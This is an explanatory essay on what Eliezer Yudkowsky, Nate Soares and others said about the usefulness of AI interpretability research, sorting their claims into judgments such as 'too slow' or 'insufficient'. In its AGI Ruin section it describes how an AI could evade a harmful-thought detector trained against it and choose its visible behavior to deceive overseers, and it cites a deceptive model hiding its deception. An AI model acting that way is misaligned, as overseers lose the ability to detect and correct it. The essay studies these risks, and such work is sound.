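# What very pessimistic alignment researchers said about the usefulness of interpretability

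## Interpretability research and the judgments one can pass on it

Interpretability research, which older texts also call transparency, tries to explain an AI system's behavior by what happens inside it. Many researchers in the field hope it will make AI safer, because people who can see how a system arrives at its outputs may catch a dangerous system before it does damage. Some of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubt that this will be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and some readers have taken them to mean that the research is worthless. Whether those readers are right depends on what each writer said and when, and on a few distinctions that people often overlook when they argue about this.

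### What the researchers do

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters, arranged in many layers. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. When the network runs, each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to the weights, and passes on a new list. Each position in such a list is roughly a neuron, and the number there is its activation. Activations change with every word the network processes, while the weights stay fixed after training.

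Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explained that engineers know exactly what arithmetic a neural network performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behavior they see. They do have an advantage over neuroscientists. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) pointed out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

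The simplest tool is the probe. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats, average the activations and get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. They treat that list as a direction in space. If the activations on a new text point in nearly the same direction, the network is probably processing something about cats. The same method applied to lying gives a primitive lie detector. Two more elaborate tools each use a second network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for a single concept. An activation verbalizer learns to describe the activations in plain English.

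Interpretability research can help establish how a model reaches an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. It might have memorized that answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers found activity in the model that represented Dallas being in Texas, followed by activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. The replacement is the important part of the experiment, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the answer would have left the answer unchanged.

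Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used plain neurons, which many researchers had thought too muddled to interpret. They traced 257 neurons with a strong influence on the answer, picked out 23 whose descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4 and watched the output. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The "state" group was the one disappointment, because changing it did not change the top answer.

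Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Arora and colleagues have since automated much of the tracing.

### What the research might do for safety

The classic list of hopes for interpretability comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Evan Hubinger wrote it down in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, who commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) Olah ranked four uses by importance.

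The first use of interpretability is auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers use every tool they have to check what it learned. If they find, for example, that it learned a dangerous proxy that happened to agree with the intended goal during training, they discard the system and try again. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", the golf term for replaying a bad shot. He says the audit helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Developers could also audit each system in a series as they build more capable ones.

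To measure progress, Olah's team played an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what was changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic later ran a looser version with a language model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a "red team" planted a flaw, several "blue teams" found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some leading developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, which check whether a system pursues aims that are safe for people. It adds that it remains unclear whether the research will mature enough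 to verify that a system is safe.

Olah's second hope was that understanding why models work would let developers design them deliberately and foresee how they would fail. In 2019, developers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored well. He also expected attitudes to change. By analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once engineers start to calculate loads, a bridge built without calculations looks alarming.

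The third use is feedback on process. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. Olah and his coauthors had already recognized the risk that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the researchers' display while doing something else.

Olah considered the last possibility, which he called microscope AI, the least likely. Developers would train a model on a large amount of data but never let it act. People would examine the model to find out what it had learned about the world, then decide for themselves what to do. Olah agreed that such systems would probably lose out commercially to ones that act on their own.

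### The pessimists

Pessimists here are researchers who think that advanced AI built with present methods would very probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky is the best known. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, its first purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon came to see aligning such AI as an unsolved problem, and the organization began working on it. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that the field's existing research would produce results in time. Soares, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, is MIRI's president and was the main author of its 2015 research agenda, according to MIRI's biography of him. He and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *The Problem*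 (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI position paper that both men co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In an October 2026 interview, Soares put the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 50 percent but denied that it was inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

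The forecast in *The Problem* is conditional on present understanding, so it implies nothing about the value of better understanding.

### Five judgments

A person who says that interpretability "won't save us" may have any of several verdicts in mind.

| Judgment | What it asserts | What the speaker can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | The research adds nothing to the chance of a good outcome | It is sound science, and it may even make money |
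| Too slow | The research would help, but it will not mature before dangerous systems arrive | More time or more researchers would change the verdict |
| Insufficient | The research helps but cannot by itself produce a good outcome | It deserves support, and a good outcome may even require it |
| Harmful on balance | The research lowers the chance of a good outcome | Its findings are true and its tools work |
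| Impossible in principle | No amount of time or effort would yield the understanding that researchers want | Partial understanding is within reach and has its uses |

The judgments people most often confuse are "insufficient" and "worthless". Suppose a scan reveals that a patient has a disease with no known cure. The scan will not save this patient, but it would be odd to call the scanner worthless. Doctors can stop treating the wrong illness and protect other people if the disease is contagious, and whoever develops a drug will need scans to find out whether it works. Amodei uses the same comparison more hopefully. In his version, a doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment, which assumes that a drug exists. Someone who thinks there is no drug disagrees with Amodei about the patient's prospects, but may fully agree with him about the scanner's usefulness.

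For example, a hypothetical researcher who gave humanity a 5 percent chance of survival without interpretability research and an 8 percent chance with it would be severely pessimistic. She could sincerely say that interpretability will probably not save us and still have an excellent reason to fund it.

Pessimists are not the only ones who consider interpretability insufficient. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by researchers who mostly work in the field, that it is not clear whether current methods suffice for the failures that matter most. Alexander calls today's tools "enough to help around the edges, but not a solution anyone should rely on". The worry that interpretability is advancing too slowly is just as widely shared. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models, and fears interpretability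 may lose. He concludes that more people should join the work and that governments should act to give it more time.

Hubinger's post already discusses the argument that interpretability research is harmful on balance. He thought it probably speeds up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, and Olah agreed that this was a drawback. Olah's defense was that the drawback and the benefit come together. If insight into models turns out to be a better way of building them than automated trial and error, AI will advance faster, but developers will understand what they are making. If it does not, interpretability will not have sped up AI, and the audits will still be useful. A commenter with the username Raemon was not fully persuaded and suspected that some understanding might be more dangerous than none, since it could be enough to build a powerful system but not enough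 to make it safe. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that the direct effect of understanding machines is that people build ones that do what they want, and that the feared effect depends on a longer and less certain chain of assumptions, though neither he nor Raemon had data to settle the question.

Barez and colleagues list other dangers, including false confidence from a partial or mistaken picture, misuse by malicious people, and opportunity cost. Opportunity cost differs somewhat from the others, since a critic may believe that interpretability improves humanity's chances and still want fewer people working on it because they could do more good elsewhere. This complaint concerns how the field divides its effort, and it fits none of the five judgments.

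As for impossibility, Olah told Hubinger that one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety was his belief that very strong interpretability could be achieved at all. He imagined translating a whole network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, yet faithful to the original. He also expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpassed it. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, doubted that the approach would work on powerful systems. He observed that people find their own concepts easy to understand, but neuroscientists cannot easily recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain. He also did not expect inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. Filan strongly doubted this method, but he did not claim that no method could succeed,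 and automated tracing of the kind that Arora and colleagues now use addresses at least his objection about manual labor.

### Three kinds of claim

Statements about interpretability also differ in whether they concern what researchers know at the time of writing, how fast they are learning, or what they could do if they learned everything they hope to learn.

Amodei's essay makes all of these judgments. On the state of knowledge, he reports that his company, Anthropic, had found over 30 million features, or concept-like patterns, in one mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion. On the rate, he bets that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. On success, he hopes for a checkup that would very probably reveal tendencies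 to deceive or to seek power. He also imagines that researchers knew every concept and every mechanism in a model and asks, "So what?", since somebody would still have to turn that knowledge into safer systems.

Evidence on one of these matters may not affect the others. A discovery made in 2026 cannot refute a remark from 2021 that researchers then understood very little, though it may well refute a prediction that they would still understand very little in 2026. Neither the discovery nor the failed prediction bears much on the claim that even complete understanding would leave developers without a design for a safe system. This verdict of "insufficient" concerns full success. A verdict of "too slow" depends on the rate of progress, both in interpretability and in AI generally, so every year of results tests it. The pessimists have mixed these claims freely in their writing since Yudkowsky's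 posts of 2021, sometimes within a paragraph, and the following sections separate them statement by statement.

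## What Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 and 2022

### The September 2021 chat

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions about AGI in a private chat room where almost everyone else was anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021).

When one participant asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the AI safety community and its recent growth, he replied, "Very grim." He thought nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects that were sure to yield a publishable paper. One exception he named was Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist. He thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but said that few others were having any, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". Another was Olah, whom he expected to get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when a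 dangerous AI arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in layer 47 of the network, but everyone would need to know "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". Yet he considered Olah exceptional in the field for still trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all". He also credited Stuart Armstrong and a few MIRI researchers, and called the rest of the field's work "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

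Yudkowsky criticizes Olah's work as too slow. The praise that follows is incompatible with thinking the work worthless, because research that adds nothing to the chance of a good outcome cannot be on a pathway to anything important. The complaint that the work will arrive too late also suggests that it would be useful if it arrived on time.

The participants hardly discussed when AGI would arrive, so MIRI prefaced the transcript with an estimate by Soares, who put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent and would not have been shocked to learn that some group was already about to build it. Yudkowsky's argument that interpretability would come too late works for any date. He compared the alignment skills that researchers would acquire over the next N years with the AI that would exist after N years, and concluded that at present rates of progress everybody dies. That conclusion depends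 on the relative speed of the two fields, so it would change if interpretability sped up or AI slowed down.

Elsewhere in the *Discussion*, Yudkowsky's verdict on interpretability was closer to "insufficient". When a participant suggested that he underestimated the value of solving small problems, he answered that people would end up facing a model that would kill everyone if made more powerful. They would have no way to read its thoughts and no safe training method whose effects would still hold in a superintelligent version. Interpretability could let people read the model's thoughts, but it would not by itself provide that training method. He replied similarly to a proposal that people check an AI's work with help from other AIs. He said nobody had given him a plausible account of how inspecting thoughts that people can understand would lead to trustworthy results from a much larger system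 whose results they cannot check.

Steve Omohundro, the one guest who let MIRI use his name, hoped to make AI safe through mathematical proof. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he recommended a type of model that is unusually easy to interpret and to prove things about. "You're preaching to the choir there," Yudkowsky wrote. He favored more legible AI but did not expect it to be enough to keep people safe. He argued that the concepts a machine develops on its own are unlabeled and match neither human concepts nor reality exactly, so a theorem about the machine's goals stated in those concepts would not guarantee safety in the outside world.

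### Opening the hood

In an online exchange from the same period, a commenter summarizing MIRI's outlook in the third person wrote that most machine-learning experiments either were not about interpretability and "cracking open the hood" or did not approach the problem in a way that excited MIRI. Readers could easily mistake this statement for Yudkowsky's. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, agreed with "most" but thought that "almost all" would be wrong. He named Olah, Noah Goodman and Julius Adebayo among people doing good interpretability work.

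Steinhardt had suggested that it would be informative to test whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. Yudkowsky replied that he would learn nothing relevant to alignment from either result. He was more interested in a project at Redwood Research, a new alignment organization that was trying to instill a rule of nonviolence in a language model, because the researchers might find out what the model had actually learned instead.

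In the complaint, the commenter treats interpretability as the kind of experiment MIRI wanted more of, though some of it did not impress them. Yudkowsky shows the same interest in what a model has learned underneath its behavior in his reply, but he was talking about one project rather than the field.

At the end of November 2021, Soares announced a related MIRI effort, the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a dataset and a further $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce it at scale. The dataset was to consist of long text adventures, in which a narrator describes a scene and a player responds, with notes on the thoughts behind each of the narrator's passages. MIRI hoped that a model trained on these would write down its thoughts as it went and so be easier to understand.

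This was not interpretability research in the strict sense, since people would read the model's text rather than its activations. Yudkowsky described the weakness of such text in June 2022, when he wrote that "words only trace our real thoughts" and that the layers underneath cannot be put into any dataset. Still, MIRI's offer of $1.2 million for an attempt to make an AI's reasoning readable is evidence that it saw value in understanding how an AI reaches its outputs, though not that it expected the attempt to succeed.

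### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

Yudkowsky's best-known statement about interpretability, from June 2022, includes the phrase "dying with more dignity". By then he had been using the phrase for nine months and had defined it.

He had already used it in the *Discussion*, when asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could. He said he did not know, and the best he could suggest was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his picture of the problem wrong in some helpful way. He thought preparing for one would probably look like trying to die with more dignity, because people who do that are better placed to exploit a miracle if it comes.

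On April 1, 2022, he devoted a whole post to the phrase. He wrote that dignity is measured in humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity. Increases from 1 to 2 percent and from 50 to 67 percent are each worth about one bit. The hypothetical researcher who thought interpretability would raise humanity's chances from 5 to 8 percent would credit it with about 0.7 bits. Yudkowsky joked that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%", but the log scale lets people with very little hope rank projects whose effects would all round to zero in percentages.

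The date caused some confusion. A MIRI colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title, which presented death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer to the last question were jokes. The colleague said that the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, although "0%" was not meant literally, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also took Yudkowsky to be recommending that people maximize the log odds of survival. Ladish disliked the slogan because he found it depressing, and he doubted that it would help him pursue that goal.

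Interpretability was Yudkowsky's main example in the April post. He thought that, at the rate of progress at the time, Olah's work would at best let somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give a highly speculative warning that a system might be starting to plan to deceive its operators. In his scenario, management asks what to do about it, and the person who gave the warning says that nobody knows. Management then carries on, because the evidence is uncertain, competitors are close behind, and nothing can be done if the gloomy predictions are right. The warning signal soon disappears. Yudkowsky did not say how, but presumably the developers keep adjusting the system until the signal stops.

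In the same post, Yudkowsky also credited interpretability with raising humanity's odds of survival, though his remarks sound contemptuous of the research. He measured dignity by those odds, and wrote that humanity would die with less of it in a world where Olah had never existed, because it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read an AI's intentions. Stronger warnings from more transparency research would add dignity, and it would add more still if understanding the danger led DeepMind and Anthropic to back off.

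Yudkowsky gave no figure for the increase, and it could be tiny. He also sometimes used "dignity" in its ordinary sense, as when he wrote about how humanity's efforts would look on its tombstone. He praised attempts at a warning that "could maybe possibly have worked" but in fact would not, though under the strict definition such an attempt earns dignity only for the chance of success it had beforehand. "Insufficient" fits the post as a whole, and "too slow" also fits the part where he describes the likely quality of the warning.

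In the discussion that followed, the same MIRI colleague was more enthusiastic. This person wrote that the biggest obstacle to alignment seemed to be that current methods produce models that are very hard to understand. Finding ways to understand them better, or methods that produce clearer models, "seems like where most of the action is", the colleague wrote. This was a personal view, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not been asked to endorse.

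### The list of lethalities

Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. Items 25 to 33 come under the heading "Central difficulties of sufficiently good and useful transparency / interpretability".

Yudkowsky had written in preliminary point −2 that he would accept any powerful AI that did the job it was needed for with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so "sufficiently good" did not mean perfect. The job was demanding, however. Somebody had to use a powerful AI for what he called a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a deadly one. In items 4 to 6 he argued that this was necessary because refraining from building a dangerous AI only delays the disaster, since about two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could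 as well. His deliberately overstated example of a pivotal act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He compared a harmless but weak system to a sponge, which does not help either.

In **Item 25**, Yudkowsky wrote that in 2022 "we've got no idea what's actually going on" inside the numbers that make up a network. He argued that graphs of a layer's attention, which show which earlier words it draws on, do not help someone who has to find out whether the system was planning to kill people. This is a stronger version of his remark about layer 47. "No idea" was an exaggeration even then, since Olah's team had been finding planted flaws in image networks by 2019. His claim about plans was better supported, because no tool of the time could reliably read them. The item alone does not imply any of the five judgments, because researchers who know almost nothing may have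 excellent reasons to keep looking. Combined with the list's premise that time is running out, it supports "too slow".

**Item 26** supposes that interpretability research has succeeded, at least for an AI still too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that "this would just result in us dying with more dignity" if DeepMind refused to run the system and Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, destroyed the world two years later. He also argued that developers who catch a medium-strength system plotting to kill everyone do not learn from this how to make a stronger one that has no such plan.

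The first reason is that an alarm stops only the developers who heed it, while their competitors continue. The second is that seeing a harmful plan brings developers no closer to preventing one. In item 17, Yudkowsky had already complained that nobody had a general method for getting particular inner properties into a system or verifying that they were there. Good interpretability tools would help with the verification, but developers would still need a way to put the properties in. A later section considers whether the second reason is correct.

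Item 26 most naturally reads as a judgment that interpretability is insufficient, but Yudkowsky also had a reason to value even the outcome he describes there. In his preface to the *Discussion*, he considered nearly the same case, in which the leading developers hold back and others end the world a year later. He preferred that to the world ending immediately, adding, "Maybe the horse will sing." The allusion is to an old story about a condemned man who gains a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. The two extra years in item 26 would likewise allow more time in which a miracle might happen.

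Yudkowsky thought people could learn something from weaker systems. In item 13 he considered deliberately producing dangerous behavior early in order to study it. He thought this would help to the extent that researchers foresee the right problems, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear, but he doubted they would manage all three.

In item 27, Yudkowsky warned about training an AI to set off a detector of harmful thoughts less often. The AI can do this by having fewer harmful thoughts or by having harmful thoughts the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, so in Yudkowsky's words the developers are partly optimizing for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". If, say, a detector recognizes nine out of ten ways of planning a theft, training against it may remove those nine and leave the tenth. The detector then flags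 nothing, and the developers can't tell whether the AI has stopped planning thefts or still plans them in the tenth way. Yudkowsky concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

This item comes closest to "harmful on balance", but the danger Yudkowsky describes comes from training against the detector. Developers who only read the detector, and switch the system off when it raises an alarm, do not directly create pressure to evade it, although they would if they kept trying new versions until one passed. Yudkowsky also granted that the training partly produces better thoughts. Olah and his coauthors had already recognized much the same danger, so Yudkowsky largely agreed on this point with one of the field's leading optimists.

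**Items 28 to 31** are mostly about checking what an AI produces. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot check every option a smarter system considers, foresee what its outputs will do in the real world, or fully check any pivotal act before carrying it out. He also argued that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behavior to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is. Item 28 applies partly to interpretability, because someone reading the thoughts of a much smarter mind would also face too many options to check. Item 31 is, if anything, an argument for interpretability, because if behavior cannot be trusted, the remaining evidence is inside the machine.

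**Item 33** is the most pessimistic about what interpretability could ever achieve. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He said nobody knew what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was thinking, partly because its numbers are opaque, but also because what lay behind them was very likely "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". If so, even perfect interpretability tools might not let researchers understand what a model is thinking.

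Yudkowsky stopped short of claiming impossibility in item 33. He said "very likely", and "translate well" leaves room for a poor translation. His claim can also be tested, at least for the kind of model he mentioned. In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, the model's intermediate step, Texas, translated quite well. But that case was small and easy, and Olah himself expected concepts to become increasingly alien once models surpass people. Item 33 belongs somewhere between "insufficient" and a guess that full understanding may never come.

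### Impossible in principle?

Yudkowsky answered this in preliminary point −1 of his list: "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He illustrated this with two formulas for turning a neuron's input into its activation. For decades most neural networks used the sigmoid, a smooth curve that is complicated and passes training signals poorly through many layers. The ReLU is much simpler, returning the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It also works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it and establish its worth. He thought alignment researchers would be working with the equivalent of sigmoids on an attempt they could not repeat. He believed ordinary human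 science could overcome every difficulty on the list if it had a century and unlimited retries.

The disclaimer covers the items on interpretability too, so none of them, including item 33, can be read as "impossible in principle". It also makes "too slow" a better reading of the list as a whole, since more time and more attempts would change Yudkowsky's mind.

Hubinger, who had recorded Olah's hopes in 2019, made stronger claims of impossibility in the comments under the list. He wrote that even arbitrarily good transparency tools cannot verify that a model is safe unless the researchers also have access to how it was trained, because a deceptive model could have encrypted its deception. He also invoked Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will show a given nontrivial behavior. He noted that researchers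 might still be able to check for some feature of the mechanism that guarantees good behavior, without having a method that works for every program. Yudkowsky encouraged him to expand his comment into a post, but said that he had been trying to list more central difficulties.

### The case for the dismissive reading

Someone who read only *AGI Ruin* could easily conclude that Yudkowsky thought interpretability worthless. In item 26 he wrote that success would "just" bring more dignity, and most people use "just" to belittle what follows. He defined dignity in another post, and a reader who had not seen it would take dying with more dignity to mean simply dying. The list also leaves out his praise for Olah.

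Yudkowsky was harsher in item 38, where he wrote that the field of AI safety "is not making real progress" and could not recognize real progress if it happened. He wrote that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere". Interpretability was a prominent part of the field, and he made no explicit exception for it. If noise drowns out good work, more funding is harmful, at least when funders cannot tell good research from bad.

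Item 38 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns AI safety in general and the people in it. Yudkowsky complained that "almost all of them" choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He had said much the same about the field and about money in September 2021, and in the same answer he named Olah as an exception. The April post, in which he counted Olah's work as a gain in dignity, came only two months before the list. He could have changed his mind about Olah in between, but he did not say so in the list. Item 38 is evidence that he had a low opinion of most alignment research, probably including much interpretability research, and that he expected little from a large, indiscriminate increase in funding.

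The same item also helps explain Yudkowsky's use of "just". He asked sarcastically why researchers who can get funded for easy work would take on something harder and fail, "just so the human species can die with marginally more dignity". Dignity here is the reward for the difficult work he wished people would do, so he can hardly have meant something worthless by it. In item 26 as well, "just" most plausibly means that people get better odds than they would have had, but are not rescued.

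MIRI's site has a revised version of the list, last updated on May 21, 2025. Items 25 to 33 and the disclaimer about impossibility have the same wording as in the original, apart from trivial layout changes, though the disclaimer is no longer numbered. The third part, on the state of the field, is much shorter but keeps the lines about real progress and the billion dollars. In the passage about harder problems, "likely to fail" replaces a definite prediction that researchers would fail, and the clause about dying with marginally more dignity has been removed. The opening remark that publishing the list seemed "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing has also been removed.

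The revision makes it hard to argue that item 26 was a careless phrase Yudkowsky or MIRI later regretted. It is weaker evidence about item 25, which described what researchers knew in 2022. An editor may have left that item alone without asking whether it was still true three years later. The cuts also make item 26 a little easier to misread, because readers of the list on MIRI's site get fewer hints that Yudkowsky meant "dying with more dignity" as a measure of the chance to survive.

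## What Soares and Yudkowsky said from 2023 on

In April 2023, ten months after *AGI Ruin*, Soares published a post called *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He begins by saying that he has publicly supported interpretability research for years and still does, but he questions whether researchers should keep publishing all of it.

### Soares on the price of success

Soares thinks that understanding how AI works helps anyone who builds it, whatever their purpose. If researchers find out how a model arrives at its answers, a safety team can use the findings to search the model for deception, and a rival team can use them to build a stronger one. He calls it "entirely plausible" that better understanding will help capabilities researchers a great deal. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to such insights, and he thought that the field needed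 to grow and that secrecy would hold it back. But he expected that a field that learned enough to affect humanity's chances would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and that its researchers would have to stop publishing before that happened.

The argument depends on the capabilities insights coming before the safety benefits. Otherwise there would be much less reason for secrecy. Soares does not say why they should come in that order, but a plausible reason is that a company can profit from understanding a single component of a model, whereas people who want to trust a powerful system have to understand everything in it that might be dangerous. Raemon had suspected something similar in 2019, in the discussion of Olah's hopes.

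Soares wanted interpretability researchers at different organizations to form a network, share their results freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. He admitted that secrecy would slow the research. He also thought that anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their insights private should start with the people who openly work on capabilities, and turn to interpretability researchers much later.

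In the same post he counted interpretability among "some of the best research" for improving humanity's odds, at least among the kinds that many people can pursue in small steps. He may have thought that a few exceptional people could do something better, but he could not consistently have held this view and also thought interpretability worthless.

The readers who replied mostly disagreed about the downsides. One argued that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few great insights, when it also produces software, which gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and change it. This reader would prefer a world where AI was six months further along after five years but everybody could easily look inside their models. Another had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to better language models, both recent and from the same laboratory, but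 had heard that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and thought developers may therefore start looking to interpretability for ideas. Soares had offered his own view as a guess.

Soares described how interpretability could become harmful on balance if researchers succeeded and published everything. He did not say it was already harmful in 2023, and he left it to researchers to weigh the harms and benefits.

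In a separate comment, he was gloomier about what developers would do when they realized their systems had become dangerous. He didn't think anybody had a workable plan for that moment. He predicted that developers would either cause a catastrophe, by optimizing against their transparency tools or in some other way, or see that they were in deep trouble, slow down drastically and look for another route. That could be a very different way of training AI, or even whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

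In either case, a transparency tool does not lead to a safe version of the system that caused the alarm. But if it led developers to slow down, it might still save everyone's life. Soares expected the current way of building AI to end in either disaster or retreat, so he preferred that people work now on alternatives to it and on hard limits to the capabilities of the systems it produces. He thought capability tests could help people set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect developers to use them for that.

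### A hundred billion dollars in prizes

Yudkowsky gave two long interviews in early 2023, the first in February with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to the *Full Transcript*, a host asked in a follow-up session whether advancing AI was fundamentally bad. Yudkowsky answered that some people in the field were "sort of unabashedly good", such as Olah, who was "taking a microscope" to the numbers inside neural networks. He added that publishing such work might advance capabilities a little, since people who know what goes on inside a model can build a better one. But he found the question of whether to keep it secret "more fraught" than it was for pure capabilities research, which he plainly wanted kept secret. Soares took much the same position in his post some weeks later.

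At the end of March, Yudkowsky talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the day after *Time* magazine published his article calling for a moratorium on AI training runs. He told Patel that alignment had looked much less hopeless twenty years earlier, because people then had some idea why an AI program produced its output. He also said he had understood the goals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, much better than he understood those of large language models. Patel asked why, if understanding matters so much, he wasn't more optimistic about interpretability. Yudkowsky moved his hands slowly to show the speed of interpretability, then very fast to show the speed of capabilities. He complained that interpretability researchers were still doing their most advanced work on models smaller than GPT-2, from 2019, when GPT-4 was already out. He had also set up a public forecast on whether,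 by 2026, people would understand anything inside a large language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI scientists in 2006.

Patel thought the comparison was unfair because far more effort had gone into training GPT-4 than into understanding it. He thought a comparable effort at understanding might succeed. Yudkowsky did not dispute this and suggested that somebody try it by offering $10 billion in prizes for interpretability, then raised the sum to $100 billion. He wanted brilliant young physicists to compete for the money instead of going into string theory or hedge funds. He said that once they had won it, people could reconsider whether they could build something smarter than themselves and survive.

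He knew that nobody was about to put up the money, and he called the idea "a fond dream of a pleasant world we could live in". But he said he chose interpretability because people "can actually see the results and verify that they're good results", unlike in much of the rest of alignment. Later in the conversation, he said that the field had failed to thrive for twenty years, with narrow exceptions for work that people can check before it kills them, such as interpretability.

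For contrast, Yudkowsky described his dispute with Christiano, in which two honest humans had argued about alignment for ten years and their audience still could not tell which of them was right. A claim about the inside of a model is easier to test, as the swap of Texas for California showed. This also explains why Yudkowsky was much more willing to spend money on interpretability than on his own institute, MIRI. When he considered on Bankless what MIRI might do with a billion dollars, his best suggestion was perhaps to pay people to leave AI development.

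Yudkowsky also shared Soares's worry that success in interpretability could be dangerous. He told Patel that if people understood GPT-4, they would know how to rebuild it much smaller, so there was "a bit of danger down that path too". He mentioned this danger only after proposing the prizes, and he did not withdraw the proposal.

Yudkowsky also told Patel that the Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI's attempt in 2021 to get language models to think out loud, had not found enough money or people and was going too slowly. He offered it as proof that MIRI had acted quickly on a small hope. MIRI had never told anyone that the project would save the world, he said, but even a little hope was reason enough to try.

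### "We are fans of this field"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about how AI companies are approaching alignment. According to the *Resources for Chapter 11* on the book's website, the chapter also addresses the place of interpretability. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote more about interpretability in the book's online supplement, where they answer readers' questions.

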